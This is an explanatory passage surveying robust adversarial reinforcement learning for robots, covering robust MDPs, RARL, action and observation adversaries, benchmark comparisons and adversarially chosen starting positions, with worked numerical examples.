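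Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the true probability, though. Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, builds the set from all distributions that fit the data nearly as well as the observed frequencies do. With a conventional 95% cut-off, the success probability could be as low as about 0.39. The stride is then worth 3.9 in the worst case, so the robot should take the short step. After 70 successes in 100 trials, the lowest plausible probability is about 0.61, so the robot should stride. The set the adversary can choose from shrinks as the evidence grows.

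The formula for V works because nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others. The algorithm can therefore find the worst distribution for each state and action separately, using the current values of the next states, then update those values and repeat. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls this independence "rectangularity" and proves that it allows the main results of ordinary dynamic programming to carry over. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the inner minimization is fast for their sets, so the whole calculation takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary one.

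Independence can make the adversary unrealistically strong. For example, a robot might have to cross two patches of floor that have the same unknown friction. On the first, it succeeds with probability 0.9 if friction is low and 0.5 if it is high. On the second, these probabilities are reversed. Whatever the friction, it crosses both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With independent sets, the adversary can choose high friction for the first patch and low friction for the second, which lowers the probability to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Requiring the same friction on both patches would remove this pessimism, but then the algorithm could not find the worst case one patch at a time.

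Nilim and El Ghaoui consider two versions of the problem, one in which nature fixes the probabilities once and another in which it can change them at every step. A wrong mass or friction value usually resembles the first, but that version appears hard to solve over a limited number of steps. They therefore solve the second, which gives a pessimistic bound on the first. If the process never ends and later costs are discounted, the two versions have the same value.

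They also prove that it makes no difference whether the agent or nature commits to a policy first, even though the agent uses only deterministic policies. Unlike the defender in grid soccer, nature chooses a separate response to each action, as if it moved second, so the agent gains nothing by hiding which action it will take.

An adversary with a capped force is a special case of nature if it can adjust its push to the agent's action. The set U(s, a) then contains only the distributions that some permitted push would produce. In the general version, the sets can include errors that no push would cause, and the designer can use data to choose their sizes. But the designer has to describe a set for every state and action, which is impossible to do one by one for Pinto and colleagues' two-legged walker, whose state is 17 continuous numbers. A force takes only a few numbers to describe, so they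 kept the force and trained neural networks as the agent and the adversary, giving up the guarantee of an exact solution.

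## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: a learned adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto and colleagues call their method *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, or RARL. It alternates between training the robot's network and training the adversary's. They wanted a policy that tolerates errors in the simulator, and they also wanted more reliable training. On hard tasks such as two-legged walking, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produced a stable gait.

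### From the average to the worst cases

Ordinary training maximizes return in a single simulator with fixed masses and friction. A designer who is unsure of those values could maximize the average return over many versions of the simulator instead. Pinto and colleagues object that a policy with a good average may still fail in many of the versions. They start from *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes only. Let ρ be the return in a randomly chosen version, and let Q_α(ρ) be the level that the lowest fraction α of returns do not exceed. The quantity to maximize is

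E[ ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ) ].

Suppose one policy earns 5,000 in eight of ten simulators, 1,000 in the ninth and 400 in the tenth, while another earns 4,000 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 4,140 against 4,000. With α = 0.2, only the two worst simulators count, and the first policy scores 700 against the second's 4,000.

Maximizing CVaR requires bad episodes to train on. An earlier method, EPOpt, varies the simulator's friction and masses and trains on the episodes that go worst. The designer then has to list every way reality might differ from the simulator, which Pinto and colleagues consider infeasible. In RARL, the adversary produces the bad episodes, because it gets more reward when the protagonist gets less. Pinto and colleagues compare this to *hard-example mining*, which trains an image classifier mainly on the pictures it gets wrong.

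The limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α, since a stronger adversary drives the protagonist into worse episodes. The correspondence is loose because RARL never calculates a percentile and instead tries to solve the max–min problem of a zero-sum Markov game.

### Taking turns

At each time step, both networks observe the state s. The protagonist chooses its motor commands a¹, the adversary chooses its pushes a², and the simulator applies both. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. If μ and ν are their policies, the protagonist tries to maximize, and the adversary to minimize,

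R(μ, ν) = E[ Σ r(s, a¹, a²) ].

Both networks start with random weights. Training then repeats two phases:

1. The algorithm holds the adversary fixed, runs a batch of episodes and uses TRPO to update the protagonist. It does this a set number of times.
2. It holds the protagonist fixed, runs new episodes and updates the adversary in the same way, using −r as the reward.

Each phase is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. This avoids the calculation that minimax-Q makes in every state, which would take far too much computation for a robot with continuous motor commands. The alternation is meant to reach an equilibrium but isn't guaranteed to, and Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable.

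The RARL adversary has a simpler reward than Morimoto and Doya's disturber, which loses reward for every push. The RARL adversary can push as hard as its limit allows at every step without penalty.

Pinto and colleagues considered two simpler adversaries, one fixed and one random. The protagonist could overfit to a fixed adversary. For example, a robot that is always shoved from the left can learn to lean left, and may then fall over when the shoving stops. Random pushes avoid this problem, but they sample only a small fraction of the many possible pushes. A learned adversary learns to find harmful pushes and changes them as the protagonist learns to resist.

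### Where the adversary may push

An adversary could share the robot's controls, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They instead used their knowledge of each robot to have the adversary target that robot's weak points.

| Task | Robot | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole hinged to a moving cart | Centre of the pole |
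| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid | Centre of the body |
| Hopper | One-legged jumper | Foot |
| Walker2d | Two-legged walker | Both feet |
| Ant | Four-legged walker | All four feet |

All of these except the ant move in two dimensions. The first version of the paper covered five tasks, and Pinto and colleagues added the ant in the published version.

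The protagonist and the adversary each had a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers compared RARL with TRPO alone, training both for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. RARL also runs episodes to train the adversary, so the two methods may have used different amounts of simulated experience. The researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method, using a different random seed for each policy.

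### Returns when nothing pushes

The paper's abstract claims that RARL outperforms the baseline even when no adversary is present. The best of each method's policies had these average returns:

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −0.7% |
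| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8.0% |
| Ant | 5,299 | 5,482 | +3.5% |

By this measure, the claim is true for three of the six tasks. The average over all 50 seeds supports it more strongly. That average was higher with RARL on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the four tasks for which Pinto and colleagues plot it.

On Swimmer and Hopper, RARL improved the average run but not the best one. Fewer runs ended badly, and on Hopper the results also varied much less from seed to seed. On these two tasks, RARL therefore helps someone who can train only a few times, but not someone who trains 50 times and keeps the best policy.

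It is less clear why pushing a robot during training should help it when nothing is pushing it. The pushes may force it to practise recovering from positions it would otherwise rarely reach, but the experiments don't test this.

### New pushes, masses and friction

For the next test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained an adversary against it, much as Littman had trained challengers against his soccer players. The RARL policies performed better than the TRPO policies. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the RARL policies had practised against similar adversaries, while the TRPO policies had never been pushed.

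Changing the robot's mass and the friction is a stronger test, since neither method had trained for it. The cheetah's torso had a mass of 6.36 in training and between about 3 and 8 in the tests. As the mass changed, RARL policies kept more of their return than TRPO policies did. When friction changed, returns fell sharply for the TRPO policies and less for the RARL policies. When both changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL policies had higher returns for most combinations.

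"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" leaves out tasks on which a change made little difference, such as the swimmer in both tests and the ant in the mass test. The evidence for robustness to changed physics therefore comes mainly from three walking or hopping robots, plus the pendulum for mass.

### What the adversaries learned

On the pendulum, the adversary's pushes depended on what the cart was doing. When the cart stood still and the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go faster to stay under it and risked running out of track. Pushing against the motion would have been less effective, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

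While the hopper was in the air, its adversary pushed the foot horizontally to impede the robot. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed it upward, which reduced its grip. A more slippery floor has much the same effect, so this may partly explain why the hopper coped better with changed friction.

### Whether the gains depend on the set-up

The 2017 experiments compare RARL only with a method that uses no disturbance. They include no policy trained against random pushes, so they can't show how much of the gain came from using a learned adversary. The places where the adversary pushed were also chosen by hand. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that RARL and many later methods assume someone has already specified and tuned the set of possible disturbances well.

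Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, ran a near-replication, and they thank Pinto for helping them reproduce the original. Their adversary added its output to the protagonist's motor commands instead of pushing on the body, and could add at most a quarter of the protagonist's maximum. They used PPO and ten seeds per task. In the first set of tests, they scaled the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole robot. In the second, they applied the highest or lowest friction to only some parts of the body.

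| Task | First tests, PPO alone | First tests, one adversary | Second tests, PPO alone | Second tests, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 1,094 | 472 | 913 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,592 | 5,664 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 6,349 | 2,908 | 3,206 |

Training against the adversary nearly doubled the hopper's return in the second tests and raised the ant's by 10%. In the other four comparisons, it changed the return little or slightly lowered it. The second tests are fairer because the first were also used to choose the training settings.

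Vinitsky and colleagues then paired each protagonist with adversaries from other training runs. The protagonists did well against the adversaries they had trained with but very badly against the others. These other adversaries had the same powers, so the protagonists had learned to resist only one opponent's behavior. Pinto and colleagues had introduced a learned adversary to prevent this kind of overfitting. Vinitsky and colleagues reduced it by training each protagonist against several adversaries at once.

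Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the original results were better because Pinto and colleagues carefully chose which leg joints to push. This is plausible, since a force on a foot resembles a change in friction more closely than an altered motor command does. But it is still a conjecture, because the two studies also used different learning algorithms and tests.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, a 2021 workshop paper by Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, compares a learned adversary with random noise. They modelled their mass and friction tests on Pinto and colleagues' code. Their adversary slightly shifted the next state that the algorithm used to estimate future returns. It made policies more robust on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but gave little or no benefit on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Across the tasks, it helped more consistently than random noise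 did. This supports using a learned adversary rather than a random one, but only indirectly, because these adversaries did not apply forces and the protagonist trained against two of them.

### Later benchmarks

Later studies have mostly used RARL as a baseline. They often compare it with *domain randomization*, which trains a policy in simulators whose physical settings vary at random. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite, measures each policy's lowest return over a range of simulators. By this measure, RARL did better than TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection against disturbance, but RARL beat domain randomization only on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. RARL's average return over the simulators was lower than TD3's in most tasks, so in these tests it traded performance in ordinary conditions for performance in the worst ones.

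*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports less favourable results for RARL. RARL's worst-case return is lower than domain randomization's in all six Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper settings for which the paper lists scores. RARL's return is negative in all four Ant and HalfCheetah settings.

The two studies therefore disagree about how RARL compares with domain randomization on HalfCheetah and Hopper. This may be at least partly because "RARL" now refers to several different programs. The second study uses DDPG for RARL but TD3, which was designed to improve on DDPG, for domain randomization. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) had also replaced RARL's TRPO with DDPG for its main comparison. It treats RARL as a search for the worst physical settings of the simulator, whereas the original adversary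 applied forces. A poor score for such a version is weak evidence against the method Pinto and colleagues tested.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, try to reduce this confusion by putting 17 robust learning algorithms into one software library, including RARL with a choice of PPO or TRPO. They tested the collection under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but both did much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. These findings describe the collection as a whole, but the last one is a reason not to assume that RARL handles changed physics well just because it was designed to.

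### Tests on physical robots

Pinto and colleagues tested only in simulation. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, built a physical version of the game. The protagonist and the adversary each controlled a motor that turned the same half-metre aluminium pendulum. The protagonist's motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly and had to swing it back and forth at least three times.

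Gu and colleagues used A3C, an algorithm that learns from several copies of the task at once. They updated both players from the same episodes rather than in alternating phases, and estimate that this can halve the number of episodes needed. Training took 1,500 episodes in simulation and about 300 more on the real pendulum. When training the comparison policy, they left the second motor attached but unpowered so that both policies trained with the same friction.

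The two policies performed about equally well on the unmodified pendulum, which weighed 271 grams. Gu and colleagues then attached weights of 20 to 80 grams to its end. The ordinary policy soon failed as the weight increased, while the adversarially trained one earned much higher rewards on average. It also recovered faster from a sudden push, whereas the ordinary policy spun the pendulum for a long time before getting it upright. As in Pinto and colleagues' simulations, the adversary sometimes pushed the same way as the protagonist, sending the pendulum past the top so that it fell on the other side.

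A pendulum is a simple machine, and the 300 extra episodes mean the policy did not have to transfer directly from the simulator. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, report a harder test on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They kept RARL's alternating phases but started from a policy that could already walk. Their adversary disturbs the robot's sensor readings, motor commands, controller settings and joint torques. It also chooses when to attack and is penalized for each time step in which it does.

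The adversary earns reward when the robot tilts, wobbles or falls, as well as when the robot's expected return drops, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Zhang and colleagues made this change because they believe an adversary trained only on −r, the negative of the robot's reward, may stop improving and become too weak an opponent.

They compared the result with a policy trained by domain randomization, using the same types of disturbance and the same limits on their size. Each policy made 20 attempts on each terrain:

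| Terrain | Domain randomization | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the robot succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts with domain randomization and 90 of 100 with adversarial training. Chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the total gap, though it could explain the gap on gravel, sand or grass alone. Zhang and colleagues also had the robot copy a 48-second dance. The policy trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained policy finished the dance.

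This is the best evidence here that training against a learned adversary helps a complex physical robot. But it appears to compare only one trained policy of each kind, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Its adversary also differs from RARL's in what it can disturb, when it acts and how it earns reward. Long and colleagues' work on four-legged robots, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is closer to RARL. It trains a walking policy in a zero-sum game against an adversary that applies external forces, and it improved the robots' resistance to such forces.

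## Adversaries that alter the agent's actions or observations

RARL's adversary applies forces to the robot's body. An adversary can instead alter the commands the policy sends to the motors or the measurements it receives from the sensors. The designer then doesn't have to choose where on the body a force should act, but still has to limit how much the adversary can change.

### Replacing an action or mixing it

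Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) defined two kinds of action adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. Let a be the protagonist's action, a′ the adversary's action and α a number between 0 and 1.

- In the *replacement* model, the robot carries out a with probability 1 − α and a′ with probability α.
- In the *mixture* model, the robot always carries out (1 − α)a + αa′.

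Suppose a knee motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the protagonist chooses 0.5, the adversary chooses −1 and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the motor receives 0.5 90% of the time and −1 the other 10%. Under the mixture, it receives 0.35 every time. The average command is the same, but a robot that copes with a steady loss of power may still fall when one command is completely wrong.

Tessler and colleagues meant replacing the agent's action to represent abrupt events, such as someone shoving the robot, and mixing in the adversary's action to represent constant interference, such as extra weight. The comparison to extra weight follows Morimoto and Doya, who treated a heavy pendulum as a light one with an opposing torque. If the adversary's share of the mixture is α = 0.1, it can reduce a full-power command from 1 to 0.8, which has the same effect as raising the pendulum's mass from 1 kg to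 1.25 kg.

The two models differ in whether the protagonist may need to randomize. Under replacement, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so the expected return is

(1 − α) × (return after a) + α × (return after a′).

Neither the protagonist's best action a nor the adversary's best action a′ depends on what the other player chooses, so each player can pick a single action in every state. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy always exists.

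Under the mixture, each player's best action depends on the other's, so the protagonist can do better by being unpredictable, as in rock, paper, scissors. Tessler and colleagues demonstrate this with a game that has one state and a reward equal to the square of the executed action, here with α = 0.25. If the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the robot executes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the reward is 0.25. If the protagonist instead chooses between 1 and −1 by coin flip, the adversary cannot predict the sign, so its best choice is 0 and the reward is 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

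Replacement is also a special case of the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent faces the worst transition probabilities from a given set. Here the set contains every distribution that the adversary could produce by taking over with probability α, so a designer can define it with one number instead of describing it separately for every state and action. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the set leaves out disturbances that no change of action could imitate.

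### Training against an action adversary

For games small enough to store in a table, Tessler and colleagues solve the replacement model by repeating two steps. The algorithm first finds the protagonist's best response to the current adversary. It then updates the adversary's policy in each state, moving it a fraction η of the way toward the action that would do the most harm if the adversary took it once and both players then kept to their current policies.

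Each repetition multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most 1 − η + γη, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the error shrinks by at least 10% per repetition if η is 1 and by at least 5% if η is 0.5. RARL's alternation has no such guarantee. The second step would be harder in the mixture model because the algorithm would have to solve a small max–min game in every state, as minimax-Q does.

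A walking robot has too many states for a table, so Tessler and colleagues adapted *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG). Like Morimoto and Doya's learner, DDPG has an actor and a critic, but its critic estimates the return from each action, and training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimates. The robust version has two actors and one critic, which estimates the return when the players interfere with each other. Training adjusts the protagonist's actor to raise this estimate and the adversary's actor to lower it.

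This version loses the guarantee because neural networks only approximate the values. For the mixture model, a second compromise is that both actors are deterministic, so training cannot find a stochastic policy even where one would be better.

### What the action-robust policies could withstand

Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 with five random seeds per configuration. They tested the final policies for 100 episodes, without an adversary, on robots whose masses differed from those in training. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The mixture often did well too, but small changes in its settings could change the results radically.

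They then used α = 0.1 for both models on other simulated robots. On most of them, both models beat ordinary DDPG when the mass changed, when random actions replaced some of the protagonist's, and when neither disturbance was present. Neither model was best on every robot, and on InvertedPendulum the replacement model did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance.

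A follow-up experiment tested where the gains came from. The protagonist collected its experience without interference, and the adversary appeared only in the calculations that updated the networks. The mixture model kept most of its advantage, but the replacement model lost its advantage. Replacement also beat the baseline when the researchers removed the random noise that DDPG normally adds for exploration. Part of its benefit may therefore come from the adversary making the robot explore more, which could also explain why nominal performance improved.

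Tessler and colleagues normally updated the protagonist more often than the adversary. In theory, the order of "max" and "min" shouldn't matter under replacement, so giving the adversary more of the updates should lead to the same result. In their experiment, it made the policies worse, but the protagonist also received fewer updates, which may be the whole explanation.

These tests used changed masses and random actions, not an adversary trained against the finished policy. They are good evidence that the policies tolerate ordinary disturbances but provide little evidence of how they perform in the worst case. Vinitsky and colleagues' protagonists, which were also trained against altered motor commands, performed poorly against unfamiliar adversaries.

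### A true state and a false reading

An observation adversary gives the policy false information about the robot's position without interfering with the motors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is slightly wrong, a route that looks safe may lead into a wall.

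In a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, the world is in a true state s at each step. The adversary chooses a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), and the protagonist picks its action from π(a | ν(s)). The next state and the reward still depend on the true s and the action. In a zero-sum Markov game such as grid soccer, by contrast, both players see the true state, and the opponent's moves change it.

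In the robot experiments, B(s) contains every observation in which each measurement, rescaled to comparable units, is within ε (the perturbation budget) of its true value. Ordinary sensor noise also distorts observations, but its probabilities don't depend on what would hurt the agent most.

For a fixed policy, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's "action" is the false observation ŝ that it shows, its reward is −r, and the world moves to state s′ with probability

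P(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

This is the same reduction that made a frozen sumo wrestler part of its opponent's environment. It follows that a best adversary exists, can be deterministic and needs only the current true state. Zhang and colleagues also show that repeated updates of a table of values converge to the policy's return under the worst attack.

### Two rooms and no best policy

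The protagonist's problem is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist when an adversary controls the observations. Their counterexample has three states, but two are enough.

Imagine an agent in one of two rooms. At each step it can stay or switch rooms, and it earns 1 whenever a step ends in room 2. The discount factor is 0.9, so the highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The adversary can make either room look like the other. The agent has no memory, so its policy depends only on which room it currently appears to be in. The returns under the worst attack are:

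| Policy | Starting in room 1 | Starting in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch if in room 1, stay if in room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 10 |
| Always switch | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 5 |

The first policy is perfect when observations are accurate, but if the adversary swaps the rooms' appearances, the agent leaves room 2 and stays in room 1. The other three policies ignore the observation, so a false one doesn't affect them.

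To earn 10 when starting in room 2, the agent must never leave it. If either appearance ever made the agent switch rooms, the adversary would show that appearance, so the agent must stay whichever appearance it sees. Always staying earns nothing when starting in room 1, where flipping a coin would earn 5, so no policy is best for both starting rooms. The example also shows why randomizing can help, since no deterministic policy earns at least 5 from both.

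This result matters less in practice because a designer usually cares about the average return over some range of starting states, and one policy can be best by that measure without being best from every state. Zhang and colleagues also suggest policies that use the history of play. In the two rooms, a policy that stores the last reward can use it to identify the agent's current room, because the agent earns 1 only when it ends up in room 2.

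### Learning to attack, and training against the attacker

Researchers first tried to make policies robust by adding attacks to ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PPO and an attack that searches for the false observation to which the critic assigns the lowest value. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO scored 4,620 without an attack. Policies attacked in half of their training steps scored −11, those attacked in every step scored −113, and neither group learned to walk.

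That attack also has a poorly chosen target. It looks for an observation that resembles a bad situation, but the observation needs to make the agent take a bad action in its real situation. Against ordinary PPO on Walker2d, the attack lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,589. Zhang and colleagues' "robust Sarsa" attack, which lowered the return to 914, first learns the value of each action for the frozen victim, then looks for the observation that produces the least valuable action.

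Even that attack scores each action as if later observations will be unaltered. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can plan ahead, for instance by making the robot tilt slightly now so that a later error makes it fall. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses such adversaries in a method called *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA). The protagonist and the adversary take turns learning, as in RARL, but instead of forces, the adversary outputs false observations within the budget.

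An attacker that learns to alter the observation directly must choose 17 numbers at every step for Walker2d, and 376 for Humanoid, a more detailed simulated body. In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed PA-AD, an attacker with two parts that has much less to learn by trial and error. One part uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction in which to push the victim's action. For Walker2d, this takes only six numbers, one for each motor. The other part uses the victim's own network to calculate which permitted observation moves the action furthest in that direction, so the attacker has to know that network.

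A smaller search doesn't necessarily take less computation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained many attackers of both kinds. Their totals average about 43 processor-minutes for each PA-AD attacker and 28 for each attacker that chose observations directly. The two averages cover different sets of settings, so the comparison is rough.

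### Returns with and without false observations

Zhang and colleagues' defence penalises the policy during training when a permitted change in the observation would change its action a lot. The table compares this defence with ordinary PPO, and the last column gives the lowest return under five attacks, including random noise. None of these attacks was trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

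| Task | Budget ε | Training | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | PPO with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | PPO with penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | PPO with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

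Random errors did little harm to any of these policies. Adversarial errors of the same maximum size reduced ordinary PPO's return by about three quarters or more. The penalty helped on all three robots, and the penalized policy on Humanoid lost less than a tenth of its return. The penalty also raised returns without an attack. These rows describe individual policies, but Zhang and colleagues trained each method at least 15 times and found that most of the penalized policies did better under attack.

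In video games, the changes can be too small to notice. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary alter each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of the full range, and an ordinary Pong agent went from winning every point to losing every point. An agent trained with the penalty still won every point. The researchers proved that no permitted change would alter any of its actions during those games, so a learned attacker could not do better. They could not prove a similar guarantee for a robot's total return, because it depends too much on how the robot's movements unfold.

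Andam and colleagues' tests make the 2020 robot results look optimistic. They trained 2,328 attackers for each method and task, using robust Sarsa, reinforcement learning that chooses observations directly, and PA-AD. In the table, "penalty" is their version of the 2020 defence, and "best method" is whichever of the eight defences they compared had the highest return under its worst attack on that task.

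| Task | Budget ε | Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Direct learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | Penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | Best method | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Penalty | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Best method | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Penalty | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
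| Walker2d | 0.05 | Best method | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

On Walker2d, the 2020 defence's return fell from 6,129 to 401 under the same attack budget as in the original tests. The policy was different from the one tested originally, so the stronger attackers may not explain the whole drop. The newest defences did far better on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the best method still lost 43% of its return, and its return without an attack was lower than that of the penalty alone.

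These results also qualify the case for learned attackers. A perfect learned attacker would always do at least as much damage as robust Sarsa, because it could copy any attack that robust Sarsa makes. Yet robust Sarsa gave the lowest return in 13 of the 24 combinations of defence and task, direct learning in eight and PA-AD in three. Many of the differences were small, but they show that reinforcement learning often fails to find the worst attack, even when one exists in theory. An ATLA protagonist may therefore train against an adversary much weaker than the worst case.

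Andam and colleagues did not include an ATLA-trained policy. All eight defences add a term to the training objective instead of training on attacked episodes. Andam and colleagues prefer this approach because it needs less simulated experience, but they note that earlier researchers have repeatedly made attack-trained policies more robust by adding the 2020 penalty.

### Whether robustness carries over

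On the same two-legged walker, an action adversary can send the motors commands that the protagonist would never choose, but the protagonist observes the result and can correct its balance at the next step. An observation adversary can only induce commands that the protagonist's network would output for some permitted observation, but it can hide the resulting stumble and falsify the observations again while the protagonist tries to recover.

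Adversaries that alter observations and those that alter actions can be compared by their effect on the agent's policy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an agent given false observations behaves exactly like one that sees the truth but follows a different policy. An adversary that alters actions also substitutes a worse policy for the agent's own. The two kinds of adversary differ in which policies they can substitute. For adversaries that replace the agent's actions, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the possible substitutes as a set of policies centred on the agent's own, whose size depends on how often the adversary may take control.

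If the walker's knee command is 0.5, an adversary that mixes in its own action with α = 0.1 can make the executed command anything from 0.35 to 0.55. If every permitted false observation keeps each motor's command within the corresponding range in every state, the action adversary could imitate any observation attack. A worst-case guarantee against action attacks would then also cover observation attacks. But the guarantee doesn't extend to observation attacks if a small error in one measurement changes the network's command from 0.5 to −0.5. Training against an action adversary does not in itself prevent such jumps.

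The two rooms show that robustness can fail to carry over in either direction. Suppose the agent starts in room 2 and a replacement adversary takes over with probability 0.1 at each step:

| Policy | No adversary | False observations | Replaced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch if in room 1, stay if in room 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Always stay | 10 | 10 | 4.7 |

The first policy recovers from a replaced action because it observes which room it is in and returns to room 2. Relying on observations also makes it fail when they are false. An agent that always stays can't be deceived, but it never returns once the adversary moves it to room 1. Ignoring the sensors protects against false readings but makes it harder to recover from a real disturbance. A policy trained to react less to its measurements may therefore become worse at recovering from a shove, although the penalty need not be strong enough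 to cause this.

The experiments on walking robots do not settle how serious this conflict is. Tessler and colleagues did not test their action-robust policies on false observations, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Andam and colleagues tested theirs against an action adversary. The Unitree G1 humanoid's adversary disturbed sensor readings and motor commands together, so the robot's success doesn't show whether training against one kind of disturbance would have been enough. Researchers could measure the conflict by freezing a walker trained against one kind of adversary, training an adversary of the other kind against it, and comparing how much its performance drops with the drop for a walker trained without an adversary.

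## Adversaries that choose the task

Adversaries that push a robot or falsify its observations interfere while the protagonist is acting. An adversary can instead intervene only before the protagonist starts, by choosing the protagonist's starting position or building the whole environment.

### Hard starting positions for a robot arm

In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling* (2020), Laux, Arenz and colleagues trained a robot arm to pull apart two entangled objects, a skill that would be useful for sorting waste. The arm holds an S-shaped piece hooked into an O-shaped one. It succeeds when their centres are more than half a metre apart, and it loses reward if it collides with anything. The researchers set up only four starting positions for training, so a policy might fail when started from a different one.

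At the start of each training episode, the adversary controls the arm for a fixed number of steps. The protagonist then takes over from wherever the arm has ended up. Let V(s) be the critic's estimate of the return that the protagonist will earn from state s. Each time the adversary moves the arm to a new state s′, it receives the reward

−V(s′),

so it learns to steer the arm toward positions from which the protagonist does badly. The two policies learn in alternating blocks of episodes, as in RARL.

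The most successful adversary controlled the arm for only one step. Training with it raised the success rate on four new starting positions from 17.0% to 39.7% in simulation and from 10.0% to 41.7% on the physical robot. The 41.7% figure has a standard error of 17 points, because Laux and colleagues tested only five policies of each kind on the robot. They had also picked this version from nine because it scored best on those same positions in simulation. All nine beat ordinary training in simulation, though the weakest reached only 18.2%.

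In a simulated maze, every training episode began in the same square near the goal, while the tests began anywhere in the maze. The protagonist solved 27% of the tests after ordinary training, 28% after training with an adversary that moved at random, and between 51% and 59% after training with a learned adversary. The random adversary rarely moved far from the starting square, while the learned one took the protagonist to distant parts of the maze.

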